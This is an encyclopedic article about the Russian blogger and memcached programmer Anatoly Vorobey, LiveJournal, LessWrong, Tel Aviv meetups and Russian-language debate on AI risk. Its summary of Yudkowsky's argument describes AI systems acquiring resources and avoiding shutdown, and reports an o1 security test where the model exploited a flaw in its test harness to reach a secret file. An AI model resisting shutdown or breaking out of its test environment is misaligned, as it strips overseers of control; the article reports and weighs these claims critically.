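# Anatoly Vorobey (avva), LessWrong and the Russian-language debate on AI risk

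## Who Anatoly Vorobey is, and the ideas at issue

Anatoly Vorobey is a programmer in Israel who has long written a Russian-language blog under the name avva. He kept it on LiveJournal, an American blogging site founded in 1999 that became a main meeting place for Russian-speaking writers in the 2000s. He also worked on the site's software. Programmers may know his name from memcached, a program that began at LiveJournal and that many of the largest websites later adopted.

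Vorobey also takes part in the rationalist community, made up of people who read and write on the discussion site LessWrong and related blogs and hold local meetups. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, founded LessWrong in 2009 as a place to learn to reason well and to discuss the dangers of advanced AI. Yudkowsky worries most that AI more capable than people will cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, which is what "AI risk" means here.

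Vorobey is a Russian blogger with a following and ties to the LessWrong community, so he seems well placed to spread Yudkowsky's ideas. Whether he has done so depends on what he has published. His standing as a blogger is a separate matter from the content of the ideas, and is much easier to document.

### Memcached

Memcached keeps often-used data in memory so that a website does not have to request it repeatedly from its database. Brad Fitzpatrick, LiveJournal's founder, started it because the site was putting too much load on its databases. He writes in *Distributed Caching with Memcached* that LiveJournal had 2.5 million accounts and ran on about 70 machines. Storing prebuilt pages would not have worked, because nearly every item on the site could have its own privacy setting and appear in many different views, so a stored page would soon have been wrong for somebody. Keeping copies on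 each web server was wasteful, because there were more than 40 servers, each running 30 to 50 processes that could not share memory.

Fitzpatrick's idea was to pool the spare memory of these machines into one shared table. A web server that needs an item runs the item's name through a hash function, which turns the name into a number. The number determines which machine should hold the item, and that machine looks up the name in its own table. Every web server uses the same function, so they all go to the same machine for a given item and need no central index. If the item is missing, the web server fetches it from the database and stores a copy on that machine for next time. A machine that runs out of room drops the item that has gone unused the longest. At LiveJournal, 28 copies of the program on ten machines held 30 gigabytes of data, and about 92% of lookups found the item there.

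Fitzpatrick called the first version, written in Perl, "laughably slow and bloated". It wasted the memory it was meant to supply and could not handle large numbers of connections. The replacement, written in the lower-level language C, ran as a single process that handled whichever connections were ready. Early versions of it still failed after about a week, because constant storing and deleting had fragmented the memory. The solution was to allocate memory in large blocks and divide each block into pieces of a standard size. After that, servers ran for four or five months at an average of 7,000 queries a second.

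Database of Databases, an online catalogue of database systems, credits Vorobey with rewriting Memcached in C and lists YouTube, Twitter, Facebook and Wikipedia among its later users. Fitzpatrick thanks Vorobey for "all of his hard work on the Memcached server" but doesn't specify who did what. The main source file of *memcached* (2003), by Vorobey and Fitzpatrick, fits both accounts. Its header lists both men, Vorobey first, and its version stamp records a change by the user avva on 24 April 2004. This is about the best evidence there could be of who wrote the software. It doesn't show how much of the design was Vorobey's, though the shared-table idea was Fitzpatrick's.

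### The Russian LiveJournal

LiveJournal was largely a site for teenagers' diaries in the United States, but it developed differently in Russian, mostly because of who joined first. Roman Leibov, a literary scholar at the University of Tartu in Estonia, began posting in Russian on 1 February 2001, and colleagues and friends followed. Urban (2018) interviewed Leibov and describes the first year's users as a fairly closed circle of computer-minded people with an interest in the humanities, in *Technology and Autobiographical Selves in Contemporary Russian Life Writing*.

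The circle stayed selective because LiveJournal's servers could not handle the growth in users, and in September 2001 the site began to require an invitation code from an existing member. Newcomers could pay instead, but few Russians did, partly because online payment was difficult. So for about two years the Russian community grew through personal acquaintance, among people in the big Russian cities, in Estonia and in the countries to which Russian speakers had emigrated. Members wrote long, polemical posts, often on several unrelated subjects in the same journal, and took visible care over their Russian. LiveJournal dropped the codes at the end of 2003, and thousands of people of every sort joined.

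The best early count, from just after that change, is in Gorny's *Russian LiveJournal* (2004), which put the Russian-speaking community at 40,000 users in February 2004 and growing fast. By April, Russia alone had 48,000, the fourth most of any country, after the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. Gorny roughly estimates that another 2,000 Russian-speaking users lived elsewhere, including in Israel. These figures cover users, not readers, and the estimate for emigrants looks doubtfully low given how much of the early community lived outside Russia.

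By February 2007, some 700,000 of LiveJournal's 12 million users wrote in Cyrillic, the journalist Anna G. Arutunyan reported in The Nation's *In Russia’s Blogosphere, Anything Goes*. Journalists in Moscow newsrooms read the site through the working day, and political organisers used it to bring thousands of people into the street. In *The Story of Livejournal*, Dragileva (2009) also describes how the site began as a tool of the intellectual elite and later attracted businesses, media and politicians. She attributes its success to Russia's lack of institutions such as free media. The Russian company SUP bought the site in 2007, over the protests of users who feared state control. By the end of the decade newer social networks had taken over most of its role, although many well-known bloggers stayed and wrote for smaller audiences.

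Arutunyan interviewed Vorobey for her article and describes him as a member of the LiveJournal team and "one of its best-read bloggers". He told her that an ordinary Russian user follows fifty or sixty people, more than an American does, and that across hundreds of thousands of users this makes the site a mass medium.

"Best-read" is a journalist's phrase, and Arutunyan gives no figures to support it. LiveJournal and the search company Yandex both published rankings of bloggers, but the rankings disagreed. Global Voices, a site that reports on blogging around the world, found the writer Evgeny Grishkovets third on LiveJournal's list, twelfth on Yandex's by number of readers, and 106th by Yandex's measure of "authority". Arutunyan's description is good reason to think that avva had a large audience in 2007, but not that he was among the leading Russian bloggers that year. It is even weaker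 evidence of his standing after 2022, when language models made AI a subject of everyday argument.

### What avva is like as a blogger

Language Hat, an American blog about languages, provides an outside view of avva. Its author reads Russian and has followed avva closely. Given its subject, Language Hat picked out posts on language and literature, so they are a poor guide to the balance of subjects on avva. They are more useful as a sample of how Vorobey argues.

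Language Hat's *ORTHOGRAPHIC PRINCIPLES* recounts a quarrel over one letter. In a post about the papal bull that reformed the calendar, Vorobey spelled the Russian adjective for "leap" (as in leap year) *vysokosnyi* instead of *visokosnyi*, the dictionary spelling. He explained that he wrote the word as he pronounced it, and readers accused him of flouting the rules and even of illiteracy.

Vorobey answered with three long analyses of how Russian spelling works. He relied on the phonemic principle, under which letters stand for the sound units that a language uses to tell words apart, even where position changes how those units are pronounced. He did not rely on the simpler rule "write as you speak", which Russian does not follow. An unstressed *o*, for example, sounds much like an *a* but is still written *o*. He concluded that the phonemic principle supported spelling this word the way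 he pronounced it. Language Hat, who had at first sided with the critics and asked why anyone would not just use the dictionary form, was persuaded.

In a second dispute, Vorobey faced more opponents. The Russian verb *zvonit'*, to telephone, officially takes its stress on the ending, but many people say *ZVOnit* for "he calls". Vorobey regarded such forms as ordinary language change that had not yet won social acceptance. He also noticed that defenders of correct Russian tended to mock a stem-stressed infinitive, *ZVOnit'*, instead, which sounds much worse and which hardly anyone says. Language Hat's *STRAW MEN AND BAD LANGUAGE* describes this observation with approval. Hundreds of comments followed, and Language Hat noticed none that took Vorobey's side. The comment count is the nearest thing to a figure for his audience, and it suggests that his readers were numerous and willing to argue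 with him.

His remarks on literature are gentler. Rereading *Anna Karenina*, he was struck by how Tolstoy's characters move between *ty*, the intimate "you", and *vy*, the polite one. Dolly and Oblonsky go back to *vy* when they quarrel. Vorobey compared the intimate form in Tolstoy to a peg pressed into stretched rubber, which springs back as soon as one lets go. In his own Russian, he said, two people who have moved to *ty* never return to *vy*, even after a quarrel, a divorce or burning hatred. Language Hat's *TY AND VY, THEN AND NOW* calls this an insight that only a native speaker could offer, but reports that some of Vorobey's native-speaking commenters disagreed. Several Russian speakers who commented on Language Hat's post also knew of people who go back and forth. These objections weaken his generalisation about modern Russian, which relies on his own sense of the language, more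 than his observation about Tolstoy.

Language Hat's *TRACKING LANGUAGE CHANGE* describes Vorobey using a caretaker's line in the comic novel *The Twelve Chairs* to help date a shift in the pronunciation of Russian verb endings. According to Language Hat's *Missing Text*, he sometimes introduces his more obscure posts by warning that they are unlikely to interest anyone.

Language Hat presents avva as a blogger who takes a small question, reasons through it at length from a principle, and does not much mind being outnumbered. That temperament would suit a writer on AI risk, but it does not indicate what such a writer would conclude, since both Yudkowsky and many of his critics believe they are reasoning from principles.

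### Yudkowsky's argument

In 2000, Yudkowsky co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI risk. Many people came to his ideas through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (HPMOR), a novel he published online in instalments between 2010 and 2015, in which Harry investigates magic as a scientist would. The novel drew many readers to LessWrong, where Vorobey has commented.

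The fullest popular statement of the case is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky published in 2025 with Nate Soares, MIRI's president. The title states its conclusion, and they ask governments to stop the development of AI that would surpass people. The argument has four main steps, and someone can accept three of them and still reject the conclusion. Saying only that someone agrees or disagrees with Yudkowsky therefore describes most people's views poorly.

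1. Capability does not bring good goals. Yudkowsky and Soares treat intelligence as skill at predicting the world and steering it towards some outcome, and such skill serves one outcome as well as another. Many people object that a sufficiently intelligent mind would also work out what is right, or that a system trained on human writing would absorb human morality along with everything else. The book's reply is that understanding a value is different from holding it. In one of its fables, birdlike aliens feel deeply that a nest should contain a prime number of stones, and some of them assume that any intelligent species would come to feel the same. A human reader can learn the aliens' rule perfectly and remain indifferent to it.

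2. Most goals give reasons to gain resources and to avoid being switched off. Whatever a system is trying to bring about, it will usually get further with more computers and more money, and it will get nowhere if somebody shuts it down. No hatred of people is necessary. The natural objection is that this describes a tireless pursuer of some distant outcome, whereas an AI could carry out limited tasks on request and have no use for power. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that companies want systems which finish long, difficult jobs, and that training for success at such jobs rewards persistence in getting round obstacles. They cite a security test of OpenAI's o1 model in 2024. The server that o1 was supposed to break into had failed to start, and the model found a flaw in the surrounding test system and got the secret file that way. The case illustrates persistence within a task well. It is weaker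 evidence that a system will form lasting aims of its own.

3. Training does not reliably instil the intended goals. Nobody writes an AI's goals into it line by line. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until the system's behaviour scores well, and many different inner drives could produce the same good scores and then come apart in new conditions. The book's main analogy is evolution, which selected human beings for passing on their genes and got creatures who enjoy sweetness and invented calorie-free sweeteners. The philosopher William MacAskill, in a critical review in September 2025, objected that evolution was not trying to make creatures that would pursue genetic fitness in unfamiliar surroundings. AI developers are trying to do the equivalent, and they can vary the training and test the results. MacAskill also distinguished imperfect goals from catastrophic ones. Yudkowsky and Soares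 reply that developers understand too little of what goes on inside these systems to aim with any precision, and that a near miss is enough: for a very powerful system with slightly wrong goals, the best available world is unlikely to be one with people in it. This is probably where informed readers differ most.

4. A failure with a much more capable system may not be correctable. Engineers normally learn from accidents. An AI able to overpower humanity would leave nobody to learn, so the methods have to work the first time, after testing only on systems too weak to pose the threat. Clara Collier, reviewing the book for the magazine *Asterisk*, objected that this depends on a sudden leap in capability, for which the book offers little argument. If progress comes in smaller steps, each generation of systems can teach researchers something about the next, and can help them with the work. Yudkowsky's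 side replies that the speed of the climb is not the point. However gradual it is, there comes a first system that could win, and nobody can rehearse that situation safely. The reply does show that some untested step must remain. How large the step is, and how much the earlier systems will have taught by then, it leaves open, and Collier's objection is about exactly that.

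## His part in LessWrong and its Israeli meetups

Vorobey commented on LessWrong about mathematics, HPMOR and the site itself. He took no position on AI risk in those comments, though LessWrong is the obvious place to look for his opinion on it in English. He also hosted meetings of the Israeli LessWrong group in Tel Aviv in 2014 and 2015.

### Corrections and plot theories

A writer on the site had introduced Euclid's axioms and explained the fifth as stating, intuitively, that parallel lines do not intersect. "No. This is bad and you should feel bad," Vorobey replied. He pointed out that, by definition, parallel lines do not intersect in any geometry. Under the fifth axiom, if a line crosses two others and the inside angles on one side add up to less than two right angles, the two lines meet on that side. Together with the other axioms, this implies that through a point outside a line there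 is exactly one parallel to it. Geometers can replace the axiom and get a consistent geometry with many such parallels, none of which meets the line.

Vorobey was right, but some readers downvoted the comment. Another user wished he had phrased it more respectfully, but confirmed that it was true because they worried people would take the downvotes to mean he was wrong. Vorobey was sometimes gentler, as when he told one user that people can usually tell when they have found a solid proof, and that the site Mathematics Stack Exchange would help with the doubtful cases.

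Readers of HPMOR used a series of LessWrong threads to work out the plot while Yudkowsky was still releasing it. One of these, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality discussion thread, February 2015* (2015), opened with one new chapter out and a second due the next day. Vorobey's guesses concern the same stretch of the story, in which Harry's teacher, Professor Quirrell, has turned out to be his enemy and questions him in Parseltongue, a snake language in which the novel's characters cannot lie. Vorobey noticed that Harry had promised not to call for help, but Quirrell never made him confirm that he hadn't arranged any beforehand. A schoolmate, Cedric Diggory, might therefore have travelled back in time and still be following them under an invisibility cloak. Vorobey thought this just about possible and hoped it was true. He also argued that Quirrell had staged an earlier fight to make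 Harry use up a hidden ally, since Quirrell controlled when Harry arrived and could have dealt with the other teachers sooner.

Yudkowsky wrote the novel to reward this sort of reading, and Vorobey evidently enjoyed it. Many people enjoyed it without accepting Yudkowsky's views on AI.

### Why people stopped posting

By 2015 many of LessWrong's best-known writers were posting elsewhere. The most successful was Scott Alexander, whose blog Slate Star Codex was outgrowing LessWrong. In June that year a user started a discussion of the problem, *Lesswrong, Effective Altruism Forum and Slate Star Codex*, and offered some deliberately poor solutions to provoke better ones, to which Vorobey replied at length.

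He began by noting that people had moved to personal blogs and Tumblr pages, where they control what happens, rather than to a new shared forum. He concluded that posting in a shared space put them off, and described three fears. Writers worry about whether readers will vote for a post or comment on it at all. They worry about comparison, because a post on a shared page claims everyone's attention. Regular readers often think they could have done without a post, so they imagine others thinking the same of theirs. Writers also worry about mean or exhausting comments. He wrote that years of status games had bred "a culture of ruthlessness and sea-lawyering" (the latter means quibbling over technicalities), and his own reply about parallel lines is a fair example of the ruthlessness.

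LessWrong already had easier places to post. Main was for polished articles, Discussion for looser ones, and open threads for remarks too minor to need a post. Vorobey argued that people carried their fears from one to the next. Once everyone posts to Discussion, Main falls out of use and posts compete in Discussion instead. People then move to the open threads, which grow too long to scan, and they feel a milder form of the same discomfort there. Having one's own blog helps more, because nobody compares the post with its neighbours and the owner can block unpleasant commenters or press them to behave. Bloggers still worry about how a post will be received, but much less without downvotes.

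Vorobey thought LessWrong had thrived at first because, for four or five years, people felt that their posts would help decide what the site became, and their enthusiasm outweighed the discomfort. Later, the discomfort remained but people had less reason to post, because the regulars had formed ties of their own, the ranking of users looked settled, and anyone who wanted to add something faced a huge archive that nobody had read in full.

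Several people in the discussion described just what he had in mind. One would excitedly start a post, think of so many likely criticisms within an hour that the idea no longer seemed worth it, and never reopen the draft. Another had received only positive votes in the past month, and explained that they now took anything controversial to Slate Star Codex, which had no voting.

Others had left for different reasons. One user who had taken up Tumblr said they had run out of material that suited LessWrong, and thought that most of the prominent rationalists on Tumblr had never posted much on LessWrong anyway. If so, part of the apparent exodus was new people settling elsewhere. Later that year the user Vaniver, in *LessWrong 2.0*, compared the site to a booster rocket that had done its job. In this view, MIRI had its funding and publicity, Yudkowsky could get on with research, and it was no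 longer clear what remained to say about rationality.

The explanations given by Vorobey and Vaniver call for different remedies. Better software might make posting less frightening, but it can't give writers something to say. In a 2016 survey on what would bring people back to LessWrong, most answers were about content. This suggests that Vorobey's remedy would not be enough on its own, though fear of posting also reduces the amount of content.

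### A blog for every user

Vorobey proposed giving each user a personal blog at its own address within LessWrong, so that people would have their own space without scattering the readers. The blogs would share one set of accounts, and readers would choose which blogs to follow and see the new posts from all of them together. Owners could ban people from their blogs or disallow downvotes. Main would return as a special blog, to which anyone could nominate a post from a personal blog. Votes would set the order, and older posts would sink, as on the technology forum Hacker News. He also suggested a page of links to outside blogs, so that LessWrong's users could discuss those too.

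He compared the reading list to Tumblr's, but the whole design is close to LiveJournal, where each member kept a journal and read a combined page of the journals they followed. Vorobey had worked on LiveJournal's software, which gave him some basis for saying he understood how much programming the plan would need.

Programming was probably the main obstacle, since another user in the discussion complained that it was incredibly hard to get developers' time for LessWrong. Discussing a different proposal, a user had also argued that abolishing downvotes mostly encourages quick arguments and cat pictures, because researched posts take a long time and seldom attract downvotes anyway. This objection applies less to Vorobey's version, because readers could stop following a blog that posted too much of that material.

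LessWrong moved to new software in 2017 and 2018, and the site now has some of the features he had asked for. A post starts on its author's personal blog. Moderators choose which posts go on the front page and pick a smaller number for a curated list. Old posts have these labels too. *Weekly LW Meetups* (2014), a routine list of events, is now labelled "Personal Blog". Established authors can ban people from commenting on their posts. But moderators, not voters, decide what to promote, and authors cannot turn off downvotes.

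Many writers also kept their own sites and copied their posts to LessWrong. In *LW For External Comments?* (2019), the programmer and blogger Jeff Kaufman observed that several of these sites had fairly quiet comment sections. He preferred to comment on LessWrong, where he already had an account and could rely on being notified of replies. Vorobey had hoped for something like this from a common platform, though he expected the blogs themselves to move there.

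The resemblance is poor evidence that he influenced the redesign, because other people were making similar suggestions. In the 2015 discussion alone, one user proposed a section for links to members' own blogs, and another proposed tying outside blogs to LessWrong accounts, so that votes on a link would count towards its author's score. A commenter on *On the importance of Less Wrong, or another single conversational locus* argued that the site should have gathered outside posts from the start. *Turning the Technical Crank* (2016) lists gathering scattered posts and comments as the first technical problem.

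### The Tel Aviv meetups

Vorobey's part in the Israeli group was largely practical. He hosted at least four of its meetings at Google's offices in Tel Aviv, including the one on 7 July 2015. The group met every two weeks, alternating between lectures and social or gaming nights, according to *Tel Aviv Meetup* (2015), the notice for that meeting. The notices call the host only "Anatoly", but the contact details show that he is Vorobey.

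The meeting most directly relevant to AI risk took place on 30 April 2014. The organisers announced it in *Israel Less Wrong Meetup* (2014) as a discussion of general AI and existential risk, meaning risks that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. They promised several speakers and assumed that attendees would know some of LessWrong's material on the subject. The topics included how to specify goals for an AI so that it would be good for people, and how likely "FOOM" was, in which an AI improves itself so fast that it soon far exceeds human abilities.

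Another topic was Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about rational choice. A very reliable predictor offers someone two boxes. One holds a small sum, and the other holds a fortune only if the predictor expected the person to take that box alone. The contents are already fixed, so taking both boxes always seems to gain the small sum, yet people who take only the second box end up rich. About a dozen people came to the meeting. One attendee said afterwards that they understood updateless decision theory much better. Under this theory, an agent follows the policy that would have looked best before it learned anything about its situation, so it takes one box.

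Vorobey provided the room, and the organisers thanked him for hosting. They named none of the speakers and listed someone else as the contact for questions, so it is unclear whether he spoke or helped plan the evening. Hosting it suggests at most that he thought the subject worth discussing. His membership of the community does not show what he thought of AI risk either, because its members did not all agree. In the 2015 discussion about LessWrong's decline, for instance, one participant called MIRI useless.

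Some people in Tel Aviv were working on the technical side of AI risk. *MIRIx Tel-Aviv* (2014) announced a workshop for 18 July 2014 on assigning probabilities to statements in formal logic, for use in updateless decision theory. Vorobey's name does not appear in the announcement.

On 10 July 2014, he hosted a social evening, mainly for members to tell stories about their social lives and ask for advice. The agenda included "LW outreach in Israel", but the notice, also titled *Israel Less Wrong Meetup* (2014), gives no details of the outreach. According to another notice with that title, *Israel Less Wrong Meetup* (2014), the group planned to return to outreach on 21 August with an overview of what meetups in other countries did and a discussion of how to attract more members, which is a different task from explaining AI risk to Russian readers.

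Joshua Fox, another member, did explain AI risk to the Israeli public. In *Talk on AI X-risk at Generalist Engineer*, Fox (2016) told the group that he had lectured in Israel around 2010 to 2012 to make a then-fringe idea more socially acceptable. He stopped once acceptance began to grow worldwide. By April 2016 he considered the ideas almost mainstream and was preparing a talk for leading technical people in Tel Aviv's start-ups.

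Vorobey signed up to speak about moral philosophy at an evening of short talks on 23 June 2015. According to the programme in *Tel Aviv Meetup* (2015), Fox would compare MIRI's supporters with followers of the futurist Ray Kurzweil, and another member would ask what people can do today that would still matter on absurdly long time scales. Vorobey was to report on some papers about John Taurek's 1977 challenge to consequentialists, who judge actions by their results. Taurek argued that someone who can save either one stranger or five has no duty to save the five merely because there are more of them. He reasoned that each person stands to lose only their own life, and that nobody suffers the five losses added together.

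Taurek's challenge has some bearing on extinction, because a common reason for putting its prevention ahead of other problems is the enormous number of people who would die or never be born. Anyone who agreed with Taurek would need a different reason. But Vorobey was due to report on other people's papers, and the programme doesn't indicate which side he took.

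## His Russian-language writing on AI, and the debate around it

A search for Russian posts by Vorobey about AI risk or language models, on his blog and in other bloggers' reposts and replies, found none. He may well have written some, so this result is not evidence of what he thinks.

Other people are known to have brought Yudkowsky's ideas to Russian readers. Their largest project was a printed edition of HPMOR.

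### Harry Potter in hardback

The translators of HPMOR had to find Russian words for ideas that had none. One part of the novel is called "Taboo Tradeoffs", after exchanges that people refuse even to consider, such as money for a life. The team asked people who had studied psychology for the Russian term, but nobody knew one, so the team chose a title that means roughly "The Price of Priceless Things".

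Mikhail Samin then ran a campaign to print the translation. It raised 11 million roubles, a record for Russian crowdfunding at the time, according to prog.world's *We give the book "Harry Potter and the Methods of Rational Thinking"*. The money paid for 21,000 copies, each in three volumes of about 630 pages. About 15,000 copies had been distributed by February 2025, Samin (2025) reported in a discussion of what to do with the rest. About 11,000 of these went to the campaign's backers, most of whom presumably already knew the book. Another 2,126 went to libraries that had requested them.

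Samin sent the free copies to winners of international and Russian olympiads, mainly in mathematics, computer science and the natural sciences. His plan, described in an earlier post, *I have thousands of copies of HPMOR in Russian*, was that talented students would read the novel, share it with friends and pick up some of the outlook of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited money and time. Emails would then introduce them to the movement and to particular causes, including AI risk. The campaign also offered winners in mathematics and computer science *Human Compatible*, a book by the AI researcher Stuart Russell on how to keep advanced AI under human control. Of the first 400 winners to receive HPMOR, about 250 asked for Russell's book too, though asking for a free book takes little commitment.

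Four people recommended the novel to the students: a science writer, a mathematics coach, a literary critic and Dmitry Vetrov, who headed a deep-learning research centre at HSE University in Moscow. Vorobey was not one of them, and Samin does not mention him in his accounts of the project.

It is hard to tell how many of the novel's readers went on to take an interest in AI risk. Samin's impression was that most Russian effective altruists had come through HPMOR and then Yudkowsky's essays on LessWrong, but that could be true even if few of the novel's readers took that path. Kocherga, a venue in Moscow where the city's rationalists met, handed out around 5,000 copies to 3,000 people. According to *Kocherga's leaflet*, most of them knew HPMOR but little about LessWrong or effective altruism. The organisers put a leaflet in with each set to tell them more.

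The olympiad project mostly stalled after the books arrived. By January 2025 Samin had contact details for 1,500 winners, including more than 60 medallists from the international olympiads in mathematics and informatics. The only follow-up had been an email to some of the younger ones about a fellowship, which a couple of them won. He had no time to do more and asked for a Russian speaker who understood AI risk to take over. He argued that writing to the medallists individually would be more useful for most such researchers than another stretch of technical work, because it might bring in several very able people.

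One reader of the LessWrong version, *No one has the ball on 1500 Russian olympiad winners*, said that this "screams 'cult tactic'" and asked whether effective altruists were supposed to be recruiting valuable people or supporting valuable projects. Samin replied that capable people should hear about what is probably the most important problem humanity has faced, and decide for themselves whether to work on it. His answer is reasonable as long as the students know why they are being contacted. But he also said that handing books directly to students was better than using school libraries because it provided their contact details, which makes the reader's worry easier to understand.

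Russian residents could not send money abroad, so Samin could not offer the books in return for donations to foreign charities. A new law against mentioning LGBTQ people in books made the novel's legal future uncertain, and he wanted to give copies away quickly. Most organisers of the city groups had left the country, and the community had largely moved online. EA Forum's *Russian-speaking EA community* lists a Telegram channel, a Discord server and a Russian version of a career guide, for members in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Armenia and elsewhere.

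### Essays and meetings

Yudkowsky's novel contains little about AI, so readers who wanted the argument needed the essays. LessWrong has a separate Russian site, and volunteers translated material into Russian. *Native Russian speakers wanted for proofreading LW texts* asked people to spend an hour or two reading one translated series and commenting on its quality. The organiser gave a contact address at MIRI, which suggests the institute had some part in the work.

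Kocherga gave Russian speakers somewhere to discuss such ideas in person. Matyukhin, who wrote many of its announcements, counted 40 to 50 rationality-related events a month and workshops that taught a few dozen people a year. A meeting in January 2017 covered timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's approach to puzzles such as Newcomb's problem, which the Tel Aviv group had discussed in 2014. Matyukhin noted that most members did not find the meetings through LessWrong.

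Alexey Turchin, a Russian writer on the risks of human extinction, came to the subject differently. A post in *avturchin's Shortform*, his LessWrong page of brief notes, is about Igor Kiriluk, the Russian Transhumanist Movement and Moscow's first effective altruism meetup. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing, and had their own reasons to think about very advanced AI.

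In 2025 Turchin also asked a language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for a full bibliography of Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on AI risk. At around the 70th item the model began to invent titles. Turchin then had another model, GPT-4.5, score each item from 1 to 10 for how likely it was to be invented. Claude gave nearly the same scores in a fresh conversation. He concluded that a model knows in advance when it is about to make something up, and that telling it to omit any item it would score at 3 or more solves the problem. The scores suggest that models can identify many of their own inventions, but one bibliography is a small test, and even real titles might look doubtful to any model if they are obscure. Turchin wrote the note in English, so it is poor evidence of what he has told Russian readers.

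Russian readers could also learn about the dangers of AI from sources other than Yudkowsky. *Обзор катастрофических рисков ИИ*, a Russian translation of "An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, is a long introduction that assumes almost no knowledge of AI safety. In February 2023 Sergei Nemalevich, a science journalist at Radio Liberty, interviewed the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who was then working on AI safety. The interview, *Where is artificial intelligence taking us?*, was published in Russian and English, with an introduction that recommended it to anyone who had not yet realised how serious the situation was.

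### Russian sceptics

At a 2021 seminar at HSE University's Laboratory of Transcendental Philosophy, Russian academics concluded that humanity did not yet need to fear a machine uprising. They thought the nearer threats were badly trained AI in important fields and attempts to use AI to control people's lives, according to HSE University's *Why Badly Trained AI Is a Bigger Threat Than a Robot Uprising*.

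This contradicts Yudkowsky less than it seems to, since he too blames faulty training rather than resentful machines. The difference is over how capable the system is. People can withdraw a bad system from a hospital or a court once they notice the harm, but Yudkowsky worries about one that has become too capable for people to withdraw. The seminar's reassurance applied to AI before ChatGPT, and it can't simply be repeated now that systems are far more capable.

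An article from the Russian International Affairs Council, a foreign-policy think tank, focused on what people might do with AI. According to the article, which was written before GPT-5 was released, systems like ChatGPT were more expensive than ordinary web search. The article predicted that smaller models that use less power would let robots act without a connection to a large data centre, and warned that the same advance could produce compact autonomous weapons.

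The mathematician Semenov (2023), in *Искусственный интеллект в обществе* ("Artificial Intelligence in Society"), reviewed public statements of concern about AI as part of a longer history in which, in his view, revolutions in information technology extend the human person. He placed the events of 2023 in the latest stage of that history. If AI is an extension of the people who use it, the main questions are who has it and how they use it. Yudkowsky expects AI to have aims of its own, and for him this is the most important way it would differ from earlier tools. Grinin, Grinin and Grinin (2024) raised much the same issue in the subtitle of an article on whether AI might become a "super mind", "Terra Incognita or Controlled Force?"

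Popular discussion in 2026 often dealt with more everyday matters. In October the blogger Andrei Masalovich, a retired KGB officer known as Kiberded ("Cyber-Grandad"), talked about jobs, children and the effect of AI on society in an interview with a newspaper in the Russian Far East, Амурская правда's *Инструмент для думающих и зависимость для ленивых* (2026) ("A Tool for Those Who Think and an Addiction for the Lazy"). He said that AI was arriving for the fourth time, and that people had rejected it the first three times because it was too raw. He left open what would happen this time. The earlier failures are a reason to distrust confident predictions, but they are weak evidence about systems that can do what the earlier ones could not.

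*How AI Could Actually Destroy Humanity* (2026), an essay in English, was published in June on Proza.ru, a Russian site where anyone can post their writing. It takes extinction seriously and argues that the danger lies in how AI carries out a task, because AI cannot criticise the method it has chosen. It rejects the usual explanation, in which a superior enemy wants people dead. Yudkowsky agrees that malice is unnecessary, but he expects a very capable system to be good at choosing its methods.
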